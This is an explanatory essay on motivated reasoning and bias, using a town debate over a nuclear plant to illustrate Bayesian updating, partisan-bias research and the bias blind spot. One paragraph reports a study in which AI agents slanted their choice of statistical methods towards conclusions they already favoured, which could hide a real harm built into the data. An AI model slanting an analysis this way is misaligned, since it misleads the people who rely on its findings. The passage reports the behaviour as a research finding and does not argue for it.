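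Equal bias doesn't make two sides equally right, either. Baron and Jost thought it made no sense to discuss bias without a standard of accuracy, and held that it is closer to the truth to say that liberals reason better in current American politics. Ditto and colleagues answered that whether a belief is accurate is a separate question from whether a person reached it in a biased way. They imagine an experiment in which liberals find strong and weak studies supporting climate change equally persuasive. Those liberals would be biased in favour of something true, as Ben is if the plant turns out to be good for the town. Two equally biased groups can also differ greatly in accuracy because one has better newspapers.

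So the meta-analysis is not evidence against the view that one party is right about climate change or taxes. It does remove one argument for that view, namely that the other party must be wrong because its members are the biased ones.

The results apply less directly to disputes over technology, because being for or against a reactor isn't the same as being conservative or liberal. Few of the 51 experiments resembled such a dispute. In one, 166 students judged a policy on irradiating food, and both liberals (.248) and conservatives (.412) showed bias. For the town's meeting, the sensible starting guess is that supporters and opponents of the plant are about equally prone to bias.

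### Clever students

In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) review many experiments and conclude that the size of a person's myside bias has very little to do with their intelligence.

Stanovich and Richard West tested this in two experiments with more than 1,400 university students in total. The students reported facts about themselves, such as whether they smoked, how much they drank and how religious they were, and rated related claims without being told to set their own position aside. Smokers were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, heavier drinkers were less likely to accept the health risks of alcohol, and more religious students were more likely to think that religion makes people honest. Stanovich and West measured myside bias as the gap between the two groups' ratings, and compared its size in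 students of higher cognitive ability and in the rest. Across this line of work they found myside bias on 15 issues, and it was not smaller in the higher-ability group on any of them.

A gap between smokers and non-smokers can have other causes, since the two groups may have read different things. Another experiment avoids this problem by giving American students different versions of the same case. Some read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in the other car in a crash, and 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. Others read that Germany was considering a ban on the Ford Explorer, with the same figures, and only 51.4% thought Germany should go ahead. The figures were the Explorer's real ones. Students above the median in intelligence were as likely to show the bias as those below it.

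Intelligence does help with some of the tasks described earlier. More intelligent people show less belief bias on syllogisms, where the instructions tell them to assume the premises and ignore what they know. Stanovich and colleagues think the instructions make the difference, because more intelligent people are better at setting a belief aside once they know they should, but no better at noticing that they should when nobody tells them, as is usual outside a courtroom.

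Nearly all of these participants were university students. Their abilities vary less than the public's, which makes any link between ability and bias harder to detect. Stanovich and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that several of the correlations were zero.

### The skin-cream table

A more alarming possibility is that skill makes bias worse. Dan Kahan and three colleagues tested this in a 2013 experiment, published in its final form as *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). They wanted to know why the public keeps fighting over questions that scientists can study, such as whether nuclear waste can be stored safely underground. One possible answer is that people don't understand the science. Another is that they understand it well enough but have more to lose by disagreeing with their friends than by being wrong.

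Kahan and colleagues measured the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each participant then saw one of four versions of a small table. In one version, the table gave the results of a trial of a new skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash got better in 75% of the patients who used the cream (223 out of 298) and in 84% of those who didn't (107 out of 128), so patients who used the cream did worse. Most people conclude that the cream works, because the 223 users who improved far outnumber the 75 who didn't, or the 107 patients who improved without it. The researchers chose the numbers so that both of these shortcuts would give the wrong answer. A second version swapped the column headings, so that the cream worked.

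The other two versions applied the same numbers to a political topic. The rows were now cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had gone down or up.

On the skin cream, the most numerate people did much better than the rest. On guns, people's answers were less accurate and divided along political lines, most widely among the most numerate. Kahan's explanation is that skilled people stop at their first impression if it suits their politics, but if it doesn't, they check the table again and find the right answer. Less skilled people, on this account, can't find it even when they want to. This became known as motivated numeracy.

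Kahan and colleagues don't consider this kind of reasoning stupid. One person's opinion of gun control has almost no effect on gun laws, but the wrong opinion can lose them friends and perhaps work. The researchers also expect such reasoning to be rare, since few factual questions become signs of group membership.

The experiment was clever, but its central result depended on fairly few people. About 280 participants saw each of the four versions of the table, and only some of them were both highly numerate and firmly on one political side.

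### Larger tests

Larger studies have mostly failed to find motivated numeracy. Persson and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) and did not find good evidence for the effect. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) lists several studies that did not find it, including a modified experiment on immigration that Connor, Sullivan and colleagues ran with 746 people in Western Europe.

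The best test so far is Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, which used a large random sample representative of the American population and five contentious issues instead of one. People read the table more accurately when its result suited their politics, even after the researchers allowed for prior beliefs. More numerate people read it more accurately whichever way it came out, but they showed about the same political slant. An older experiment by Klaczynski and colleagues, which used flawed studies instead of tables, found a similar pattern. People with greater verbal ability were better at criticizing studies on both sides, but they did not show a smaller gap between the two.

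Sometimes no partisan slant appears. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them.

Part of Kahan's idea may still be right. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand ran three studies that separated people's party from what they already believed about the facts. Party affected how people judged the evidence, but no more strongly in more sophisticated people. Existing beliefs tended to have a stronger effect in more sophisticated people. In a study of 1,000 adults, *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) also found motivated numeracy when they sorted people by prior attitude, but not when they sorted them by political identity. So skilled people may rely more on what they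 already think about guns, without any wish to please their friends or any other motive. Stagnaro and colleagues, who had the better sample, found no sign that skill hurt anyone.

Yu and Opfer also showed some participants the same data on number lines. Accuracy was 75% higher than with tables, whether or not the subject was political. Clearer charts may help a public meeting more than a more intelligent audience would.

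### Education and allies

These experiments measured cognitive ability and numeracy, not years of schooling, and they didn't test experts on their own subject. Despite these limits, they are a fair guide to what someone at the town's meeting can infer from a speaker's qualifications.

Suppose Clara has a doctorate in engineering. A supporter of the plant should expect fewer errors in her figures than in most people's, even in figures that weaken her case. He shouldn't assume that she has looked as hard for evidence in the plant's favour as for evidence against it. He also has no grounds for the popular claim that educated opponents are better at fooling themselves, because that claim depends on motivated numeracy.

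He should treat qualifications on his own side the same way, though he is more likely to make a mistake there. If Ben turned out to be a statistician, his eleven quiet years would be no better an argument for the plant.

Other traits may protect people better than intelligence does. Dolan (2022), in *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias*, reports research led by Shauna Bowes at Emory University in which people who scored high on intellectual humility showed less myside bias. This is only an association, and it's hard to use at a meeting because listeners don't know how a speaker would score. They can at least notice whether the speaker ever mentions a fact that hurts their own case.

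## When is unequal treatment of evidence a bias, and when is it reasonable?

If a neighbour says she saw a fox in her garden last night, most people believe her. If she says she saw a wolf, they ask how dark it was. They are right to ask for more evidence of a wolf, because wolves hardly ever turn up in gardens. Baron and Jost raised a similar objection to the experiments on partisan bias, arguing that someone who marks down a surprising study may only be using what they already know.

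Whether this excuses a particular person depends on how much extra doubt is reasonable. In their review of the history of psychological research on bias, Hahn and Harris (2014) stress that measuring a bias requires a model of ideal reasoning to compare people with. The usual model is Bayes' rule, which gives the exact amount a piece of evidence should change someone's mind.

### Two readers and one study

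Two residents of the town, Erin and Felix, have been reading about the reactor the town might buy. Erin thinks there is an 80% chance it is safe, and Felix thinks there is a 20% chance. Statisticians call such a figure a prior, the probability a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence. Neither has money in the project or friends in either camp, and neither cares how the question turns out.

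Then researchers publish a study that finds the reactor unsafe. Erin and Felix both think that 70% of such studies are sound and that a sound study always gets the right answer. They think the other 30% are so poor that their results are random, with "safe" and "unsafe" equally likely.

Erin can work out what to believe by imagining 100 reactors like this one, each with one study. By her prior, 80 are safe and 20 are unsafe. Sound studies of 14 of the unsafe reactors find all 14 unsafe, and poor studies of the other 6 find 3 unsafe. Sound studies of 56 of the safe reactors find all 56 safe, and poor studies of the other 24 find 12 unsafe. In total, 29 studies find a reactor unsafe. Felix does the same calculation, starting with 20 safe reactors and 80 unsafe ones.

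| "Unsafe" results among 100 reactors | Erin | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Sound study, unsafe reactor | 14 | 56 |
| Poor study, unsafe reactor | 3 | 12 |
| Poor study, safe reactor | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 29 | 71 |
| Chance that the reactor is safe | 12/29 = 41% | 3/71 = 4% |
| Chance that this study is sound | 14/29 = 48% | 56/71 = 79% |

Erin now gives the reactor a 41% chance of being safe, and Felix gives it 4%. Erin thinks the study is slightly more likely to be poor than sound, while Felix is fairly confident in it. If a psychologist asked them how convincing the study was, their answers would look much like those of the Stanford students who read about the death penalty, even though neither Erin nor Felix has any motive to favor one conclusion.

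The same calculation is shorter with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the reactor is unsafe, a study of this kind has an 85% chance of finding it unsafe (the 70% that are sound, plus half of the other 30%). If the reactor is safe, that chance is 15%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 85 divided by 15, or about 5.7. Under Bayes' rule, people multiply their odds by this ratio, so Erin's odds that the reactor is unsafe go from 0.25 to about 1.4, and Felix's go from 4 to about 23. They give the study the same weight and differ only in their starting odds.

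Erin was fairly sure that the reactor was safe, and by Bayes' rule she should now be a little less sure. If she says she is still 80% sure, she can't justify that by her prior, because she agreed beforehand that most such studies are sound.

The rule also takes priors as given. If Erin got her 80% from the manufacturer's brochure, her view is still poorly founded, even though she handled the new study correctly.

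### Grading the method

Erin's 48% is her estimate of how likely it is that this is one of the sound studies and not one of the random ones. That estimate should depend on the result, just as it did with the wolf. Other questions are about the method the researchers describe, such as how many reactors they looked at and whether they compared those reactors with anything. The description is the same whichever way the result came out, so Erin's marks for the method should be the same too. If she thinks twelve reactors are too few to show danger, she should also think they are too few to show safety, unless she can name a reason why danger needs more.

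In practice, these questions can be hard to separate. No description of a study is complete, so a surprising result is some reason to suspect a mistake that the researchers didn't mention. Erin can include that suspicion in her 48%, but it doesn't make the sample smaller. She can also reasonably check surprising studies more closely, since more of them are wrong, as long as she remembers that the studies she checked less closely have flaws too.

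Erin could also easily count her prior twice. Suppose she notices that she now gives the study only a 48% chance of being sound, so she goes back to her original 80% and redoes the sum with 48% in place of 70%. She gets a 58% chance that the reactor is safe, when the right answer was 41%. Her prior had already lowered the study's chance of being sound from 70% to 48%, so using 48% in the sum counts the prior again. Someone with no stake in the reactor could make this mistake, but it always favours what the person already thought.

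The psychologists Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto tested whether people judge a study's method separately from its result. In the four studies of *Of preferences and priors*, with 4,010 participants in total, some people rated the quality of politically relevant research before they knew whether its results suited their side, and others rated the same research after seeing the results. The first group's ratings measure what people thought of the method alone, so they serve as a baseline for the second group's.

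People who knew the results departed from that standard, with ratings that leaned towards what they wanted to be true and, separately, towards what they already believed. These can differ, since someone may want strict gun laws while doubting that they reduce crime. Celniker's dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022), therefore measures people's support for a policy separately from their beliefs about its effectiveness.

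Some of the effect of prior beliefs may be reasonable, if participants took a question about quality to mean "How likely is this to be right?" The effect of preferences is harder to justify, because wanting a result is not evidence of how well researchers obtained it. But a few survey questions measure a person's prior beliefs only roughly, so an unmeasured belief could look like a preference.

When people rate evidence, researchers see the rating but not most of the steps that led to it. They can see more of the steps with AI agents, programs that choose and run their own analyses, because they can log what the agents do. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents invented medical records for 20,000 patients and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang labeled the exposure alcohol in some runs, COVID-19 vaccination in others and "X" in the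 rest, but the numbers were the same under every label. The agents concluded that the exposure was harmful most often when it was labeled alcohol and least often when it was labeled vaccination. This pattern matched what the models had rated as likely before they saw any data.

That difference could be reasonable, since alcohol is more likely than a vaccine to cause cancer. But some agents also ran more analyses or chose different methods depending on the label. The choice of method mattered because Yang had built a real harm into the records and designed them so that adjusting for clinic visits after the exposure would hide some or all of it. Yang says a Bayesian combines the evidence with a prior but doesn't slant the analysis to get a result that fits the prior. Yang considers the evidence for this slanting only suggestive. It was clearest in the medical task and weaker in similar tasks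 about election fraud and war.

### A wish can look like a prior

Suppose a third resident, Gus, hopes for a job at the plant. A fair reader who knew what he knows would give the reactor a 50% chance of being safe, but Gus's hope multiplies his odds by four, so he says 80%, as Erin does. After the new study comes out, the fair reader would drop to 15%. Gus's hope multiplies those odds by four as well, so he arrives at 41%, the same as Erin. If Gus and Erin read ten more studies, they would still agree after each one.

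The political scientist Andrew Little proved a general result of this kind in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. In a simple model where people want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion, every motivated reasoner has what Little calls a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unmotivated person with a different prior who would hold the same beliefs after seeing any evidence. An observer who sees only how Erin and Gus respond to studies therefore cannot tell which of them wants the plant.

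A common test for motivated reasoning is to give two political groups the same information and see whether they respond differently. By the theorem, that comparison has no value for detecting motives. Someone accused of motivated reasoning also can't clear themselves by showing that a Bayesian with a suitable prior would have reacted as they did, because Gus could show that too.

The theorem assumes that a wish works as Gus's does, tilting him towards a conclusion to the same degree whatever he reads. This sort of wish is the least harmful in the long run, because people with different motives converge as evidence accumulates. A single study like the one Erin read would more than cancel Gus's hope, since it would divide his odds by 5.7 and his hope multiplies them by only 4. But a wish may also affect which studies Gus reads, which sentences he remembers and which flaws he looks for. These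 effects can do more lasting damage, and experimenters may be able to detect them.

### Distrust and denial

In the United States, Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to think that human activity is a main cause of climate change. A popular explanation is that climate sceptics reject evidence because it contradicts what they want to believe. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most of the evidence for this explanation fits another equally well. People may be trying to get the right answer but disagree about whom to trust.

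In one experiment, Bolsen and Druckman showed people a message about the scientific consensus on climate change. The message made most groups more likely to believe that humans are causing climate change, including Republicans who knew little about the subject. The beliefs of Republicans who knew a lot did not change. They may have dismissed the message because they disliked it. Or they may have had little confidence in climate scientists, in which case a statement about what those scientists think should not have changed their beliefs much.

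People's choice of media is ambiguous in the same way. Another study found that people who were certain about global warming later made less use of conservative media, which tend to be sceptical of it. They may have wanted reassurance, or they may have judged those outlets unreliable, as most climate scientists would.

Druckman and McGrath allow an accurate reasoner to distrust a source, but not to discount evidence just because it contradicts their belief on the point at issue. Erin meets this standard as long as she doesn't count her prior twice, because she and Felix gave the study the same weight. Disagreements like theirs can still lead to honest distrust of a source. If soundness is a trait of the institute behind the study as well as of the study itself, Erin will end up trusting the institute less than Felix does. When it next reports on something else, such as wind turbines, they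 will reasonably give that report different weight.

Unbiased reasoning can still lead to bad conclusions. In one experiment, a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that scientists agree about climate change. Other studies found that people believe in climate change more on unusually warm days, whatever their politics. In both cases, people on each side updated their beliefs in the same way, but on bad evidence. Researchers make a mistake when they decide for themselves which sources are credible and then assume that anyone who disagrees isn't seeking the truth.

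How to persuade someone depends on which explanation is right. If opponents of the town's plant distrust the national regulator, a report from a university they trust might change their minds. If they are determined to oppose the plant, they will find fault with the university too, and giving them a reason to care about accuracy may work better.

In one experiment, Bolsen and colleagues did give people such a reason. They described a 2007 American energy law and told some participants that Democrats had endorsed it and others that Republicans had. People who did not expect to have to justify their opinion of the law supported it when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. Among those who did expect to, the endorsements made no difference. If party endorsements had worked only as honest information, they should have mattered to those people too. Druckman and McGrath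 point out that the experiment covered a single topic and used unusually explicit instructions. They also concede that they may have looked for ambiguous evidence themselves.

### Experiments that remove the prior

The economist Michael Thaler found a way to measure motives without guessing anyone's prior. For *The Fake News Effect* (2022), Thaler asked Americans factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree. In one, he told them that the rate of murder and manslaughter was 54 per million people in 2008 and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Participants gave a figure they thought was as likely to be too high as too low.

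A message then told each participant that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants estimated the chance that it came from True News, and a more accurate estimate improved their chance of a $10 bonus.

The message gives no evidence about which source sent it. Someone who thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below their guess should expect both True News and Fake News to send "higher" half the time. Strong opinions about crime don't change this, because the guess already reflects them. So someone without a motive should trust "higher" and "lower" equally.

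Among the 987 people who passed the attention checks in Thaler's experiment, those who preferred one party thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it suited that party. The gap was larger for stronger partisans, and it was clear on eight of the nine political topics, which included climate change and gun laws. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, people's trust in the messages fell between their trust in political messages that suited their party and in those that didn't. Thaler found the same pattern in a second sample a year later.

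People also trusted Fake News more than True News on the political topics. Their guesses tended to be wrong in the direction that suited them, so the messages they welcomed, which pushed them further that way, tended to be false.

The design relies on people reporting a guess that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, and Thaler's checks suggest that misreporting doesn't explain the result. The design is precise but less realistic, since real newspapers don't report that the answer is higher than their readers think.

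Another approach is to assign people to a side they have had no time to form beliefs about. In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) report two experiments with 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a fake personality test that randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true.

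Hubeny and colleagues put people on random teams, which, unlike Democrats and Republicans, don't differ in what they have read. This let them measure separately how well participants told true statements from false ones and how readily they accepted statements of either kind. Participants more readily accepted statements that flattered their own team, even though the teams had started with the same knowledge. A few minutes on a made-up team was enough to produce this effect. Some participants may have been playing along, but they can't have been drawing on knowledge that the other team lacked.

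In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) gave some people a real fact relevant to a political value judgement and asked for their view. They asked others what their view would be if the same fact were true. People's views shifted less in response to the real fact, particularly when it was unwelcome. Motivated reasoning would explain this, since a supposition doesn't threaten anyone's actual opinion. But people can also honestly doubt a real fact, whereas a supposition is stipulated to be true, so this test doesn't remove the influence of prior beliefs as completely as Thaler's does.

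### Knowing one's side first

Under Bayes' rule, the order in which evidence arrives doesn't matter. Suppose Erin is 80% confident that a reactor is safe, then reads two studies of equal quality, one finding it unsafe and the other finding it safe. She divides her odds of safety by 5.7 and multiplies them by 5.7, in whichever order, and ends at 80% again. For someone with a motive, it matters whether he learns which side he is on before or after reading the evidence, because he can filter the evidence as he reads only if he already knows his side.

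Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested this in two experiments, each with 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans. The topics were real ballot measures that voters in various states had recently decided, such as a plan to let Colorado voters rank candidates in order of preference. Each measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present it as either a Democratic or a Republican cause.

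In the first experiment, participants read a short argument for or against a proposal and saw which politicians supported and opposed it. Half the time they saw the politicians' positions first. The results showed many of the usual signs of bias. When an argument agreed with their initial opinion, people rated it about 10 points higher out of 100. Learning that their own party, but not the other, supported a proposal raised their chance of voting for it by about 12 points, more than twice the effect of reading a favourable argument.

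But the party's endorsement had no more effect when people saw it before the argument than when they saw it afterwards, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an extra effect of even one point. So there was no sign that knowing their party's position distorted how people read the argument. They may simply have treated the endorsement as useful information about an unfamiliar proposal and, like Erin, found arguments against their own view less credible.

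In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to write a case for or against a proposal and offered a bonus for persuasive writing. Everyone first read four short pieces of information about the proposal. Some learned which side they would argue before reading, and others only afterward.

Being told to argue for a proposal is no evidence that it is a good one. Yet among people who learned their side after reading, those who argued for the proposal were about 7 points more likely to vote for it than those who argued against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12 points. The extra 5 points or so violate Bayes' rule, because both groups had received the same information by the end.

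About half of this extra gap appeared while people were reading, though this finding is less secure than the main result because Little and Nunnari had not planned the analysis in detail. Those who already knew their side also used more of the helpful information when they wrote their arguments. They did not clearly remember it better, so selective memory probably explains little of the effect.

### Advocates and bystanders

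The first of these experiments seems to contradict Thaler's, which found that party loyalty did distort people's judgement. The topics probably account for some of the difference. Thaler asked about crime, immigration and climate change, on which most partisans already preferred certain answers. Little and Nunnari needed proposals that hadn't yet become party causes, and they acknowledge that their test would be hard to run on abortion or taxes. Their result still fits the judgement of *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) that earlier research does not show partisan motivated reasoning to be pervasive or inevitable.

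This suggests caution about accusing the townspeople in the audience of bias. A resident who finds a critical study of the reactor unconvincing may be an Erin and not a Gus, especially if she has never taken part in the argument. There is more reason to suspect the people whose job is to argue. The utility's spokesman and the organizer sent by a national campaign to oppose the plant both knew which side they were on before they opened the safety reports, though both can be sincere.

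Little and Nunnari conjecture that political professionals may be more prone to motivated reasoning than voters, although research on biased beliefs has concentrated on voters. Politicians and activists may care more about accuracy than ordinary citizens do, but they also have more reason to want a particular answer and spend far more time arguing. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly by using the same design on both groups. The closest evidence comes from field experiments at two international debating competitions, where organizers assigned sides at random and debaters' beliefs tended to move towards the side they had to defend.

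We can sometimes check whether someone studied an issue before or after taking up a cause. An engineer who studied reactors for twenty years and then joined the campaign against the plant is in a better position than one who joined first and read afterwards, even if they give the same speech. The distinction is less clear for professionals than for the participants in the experiment, because campaigners keep reading for years after choosing a side, and even the engineer who studied first will filter what she reads next.

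Bystanders can quickly become advocates. The participants in the second experiment were ordinary people online who wrote a few short arguments for a small bonus, on proposals that most of them had no stake in. A resident who agrees to speak for the plant and then reads the reports is in much the same position.

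## Why do opponents look biased and allies look reasonable?

Ditto and colleagues asked 951 American visitors to YourMorals.org, a website that runs psychology surveys, how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Democrats thought the average Republican was substantially more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the reverse. Politicians and pundits on both sides use the same insults, such as "drinking the koolaid".

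The 51 pooled experiments found almost no difference between the two sides, so both groups probably exaggerated the gap. Psychologists usually explain this as an illusion people have about themselves. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that much of it follows simply from having opinions, and that even careful, rational people will often see their opponents as biased.

### Naive realism

In the 1990s, the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward proposed that people ordinarily assume they see the world as it is, without any interpretation of their own. They called this naive realism, a term philosophers use for a different idea about perception. In their account, people expect every reasonable person with the same information to agree with them. They conclude that anyone who disagrees lacks information, can't think properly, or is biased by ideology or self-interest.

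Suppose Clara explains her case against the nuclear plant to Ada, who still supports it. Clara assumes Ada hasn't seen the figures on delays and sends them to her. Ada reads them and doesn't change her mind. Clara knows Ada isn't stupid, so she decides Ada must be biased because her father worked at a reactor. Clara hasn't considered that Ada might care more about deaths from coal than about a few years' delay, or might have a reasonable but different reading of the figures.

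People find it hard to notice how much they add to what they perceive. Ross and Ward illustrated this with an experiment by Elizabeth Newton, in which participants tapped out the rhythms of well-known songs. The tappers could hear the tunes in their heads and guessed that listeners would recognize about half of them, but the listeners recognized 3 out of 120.

Ross also studied how people explain each other's opinions. Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist* describes research in which students thought rational considerations had shaped their own views more than biased thinking had. When they read questionnaires from their peers, they thought the same about those who agreed with them, but blamed sources of error for the views of those who disagreed.

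Naive realism can therefore explain why people question their allies' reasoning less than their opponents'. If the plant seems obviously safe to a supporter, they have no reason to ask how Ben came to believe it is safe.

### The hostile media effect

In 1985, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported an experiment in which they showed the same American television news reports to students who supported Israel and students who supported the Arab side. The reports covered the 1982 massacre in Beirut, in which a Lebanese militia allied with Israel killed civilians in refugee camps. Each group thought the reports and the journalists behind them were biased against its side, and expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against it. This became known as the hostile media effect.

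Vallone and colleagues suggested two causes. Each group recalled more negative than positive references to its own side. The groups also had different ideas of fairness, and a report that gives both sides equal weight seems slanted to someone who is sure that one side is to blame. Students who knew more about the events saw more bias, so ignorance doesn't explain the effect.

Suppose the town's newspaper gives Ada's death rates and Dev's story about the woman with cancer the same amount of space. A supporter of the plant complains that the paper treated an anecdote like a study. An opponent who is sure that reactors cause cancer complains that the paper gave half the article to the industry. The supporter has a point, because Ada's evidence is better. A person who sees bias against their side can be right, but the article can't be slanted against both sides at once.

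### The bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross gave people short descriptions of common biases and asked how susceptible they and others were to each. Depending on the study, the others were the average American, classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. People thought themselves less susceptible than others. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers later replicated these results in experiments they had planned in advance. Forensic experts similarly consider bias a problem among other experts but see much less of it in their own judgements.

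Pronin argues that people use different evidence to judge themselves and others. In 2007, Pronin and Matthew Kugler asked participants how they had made their ratings. When judging themselves, participants relied more on looking inward for thoughts and motives that might produce the bias. When judging others, they relied more on how people in general behave. Looking inward seldom reveals a bias, because most biases work without the person noticing. Ben looks inward, finds no wish to mislead anyone and concludes that he is being fair. He would learn more from his behaviour, since he always mentions the eleven quiet years but never accidents elsewhere.

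The blind spot can extend to people who share one's views. A 2023 *Public Discourse* review of Kelly's book *Bias* describes a colleague who supported abortion rights and couldn't see how the reviewer, who opposed abortion, could teach the subject fairly. When the reviewer asked whether a professor who supported abortion rights would have the same difficulty, the colleague replied, "But that's different."

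Mandel and colleagues suspected that the blind spot might come partly from how researchers ask about it. Participants first read that people tend to show a certain bias. When researchers then ask about the average person, participants can repeat what they just read. But the description doesn't tell them whether they show the bias themselves, so they have to work that out.

In their first experiment, 653 Americans and Canadians rated themselves and the average survey respondent on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much so). The researchers used 14 biases and gave each person seven of them. These are some of the average ratings:

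| Bias | Average respondent | Oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 4.80 | 4.16 |
| Disconfirmation bias | 4.81 | 4.47 |
| Favouring one's own group | 4.48 | 3.98 |
| Self-interest | 5.08 | 4.66 |
| All 14 biases | 4.73 | 4.20 |

People rated themselves as less prone than others to all 14 biases. They still admitted to some bias, with an average self-rating slightly above the middle of the scale. The researchers then told them that 70 to 80% of people consistently rate themselves better than average. Of the 653 participants, 58% still said objective measures would agree with their self-ratings.

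Some of the results fit the idea that participants were repeating what they had read. Their ratings of others varied less than their ratings of themselves, and 74% rated others above the midpoint on average, while only 50% rated themselves above it. The second result is weak evidence, because a real blind spot would produce it too. Across two experiments with 1,057 people in total, Mandel and colleagues found more support for their explanation than for Pronin's or for a third idea, that people who claim to be less biased than others really are.

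The blind spot appears reliably in surveys, but it may not be entirely a failure of self-knowledge. Question wording is a less likely explanation for the YourMorals.org results, because Ditto and colleagues asked the same thing about both parties. The wording therefore gave Democrats no more reason to mark down Republicans than it gave Republicans to mark down Democrats.

### Stupid or wicked?

The American columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote in 2002 that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. Rachel Hartman, Neil Hester and Kurt Gray tested this in four studies with 1,660 people, reported in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* (2023). Both sides saw their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral, both in general and when judging people who disagreed with them on specific issues.

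These studies were about American parties. In the town, an opponent might think Ben is a fool but the company that wants to build the plant is wicked, because the company stands to make money.

### Kelly's argument

Kelly accepts that people see opponents as more biased than allies and themselves as less biased than their peers, but he attributes this to the nature of bias. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, he argues that typical cases of bias involve systematic departures from a genuine norm, or standard of correctness. A criminal court, for example, should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A judge who sometimes fails to do so because the evidence is poor isn't biased, but one who assumes that defendants of a particular race are probably guilty is, because his mistakes follow a pattern.

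Kelly then points out that anyone who holds a belief must think that people with incompatible beliefs are mistaken. As Public Discourse recounts, he imagines a religious student who believes his own religion's doctrines but won't say that other religions are wrong, a stance Kelly calls "rationally unstable".

Suppose Clara and Ada each make ten estimates about the plant, including its cost, the length of the delay and the chance of an accident. Ada's estimate is more favourable to the plant every time. Clara believes her own figures, so she must think Ada has made ten mistakes in the same direction. If Ada's mistakes were random and independent, all ten would favour the plant only about once in a thousand times (1 in 2^10). Clara therefore has good reason to think Ada's errors are systematic, which on Kelly's account makes Ada biased. She can conclude this without knowing anything about Ada's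 father or how Ada arrived at her figures.

Ada can reason the same way about Clara. Kelly thinks this can happen even when two people are equally rational and have the same evidence and arguments. It also explains why people accused of bias often accuse their accuser in return. If Ada thinks Clara's figures are slanted against the plant, she will also think Clara sees bias in her only because Clara is judging her against those figures.

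The argument doesn't cover every disagreement. If Clara and Ada differed on only one estimate, or if Ada's figures were sometimes more favourable to the plant than Clara's and sometimes less, Clara would have to think Ada was mistaken, but not that she was biased. And if Clara were only slightly confident in her own figures, she could be only slightly confident that Ada was biased.

The same reasoning explains why people miss their own bias. When Clara compares Ada's figures with her own beliefs, she finds a pattern of mistakes, but her own figures match those beliefs. Kelly concludes that introspection would be an unreliable way for any creature to detect its own bias, however its mind worked, and that "even God could not have made us" reliable at it.

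A supporter of the plant agrees with her ally Ben that it is safe, so she sees no bias when she compares his conclusion with what she believes is true. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion, so she can still recognize the flaws in Ben's argument without changing her mind about the plant. Kelly's argument helps explain why people overlook bad reasoning among their allies, but it doesn't excuse them.

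### Objections and replies

Kelly's argument supports a weaker charge than people usually make. Suppose Ada took all ten estimates from a government report she had good reason to trust, and the report was wrong. Her mistakes all go in the same direction, but she followed her evidence. Clara can infer from their disagreement that Ada's figures are systematically off, but not that Ada reasoned badly or wanted to reach her conclusion.

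In *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly uses the word "biased" very broadly. Kelly says people can be biased because of their social environment even if their minds are working perfectly, and that rationality can sometimes require them to be biased. Most people who call an opponent biased are making a more serious criticism.

Other critics have questioned Kelly's definition. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, notes that a person who always mispronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a norm but isn't biased. Conversely, human vision has a bias towards assuming that light comes from above, which helps people see depth. Kelly answers that he is offering a more precise version of an everyday concept, which needn't match every use of the word, and that "bias" also has a sense that implies no fault. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that the word has such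 a sense and argues that appealing to one doesn't protect the definition from counterexamples. In *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly maintains that people can properly use the word without criticizing anything.

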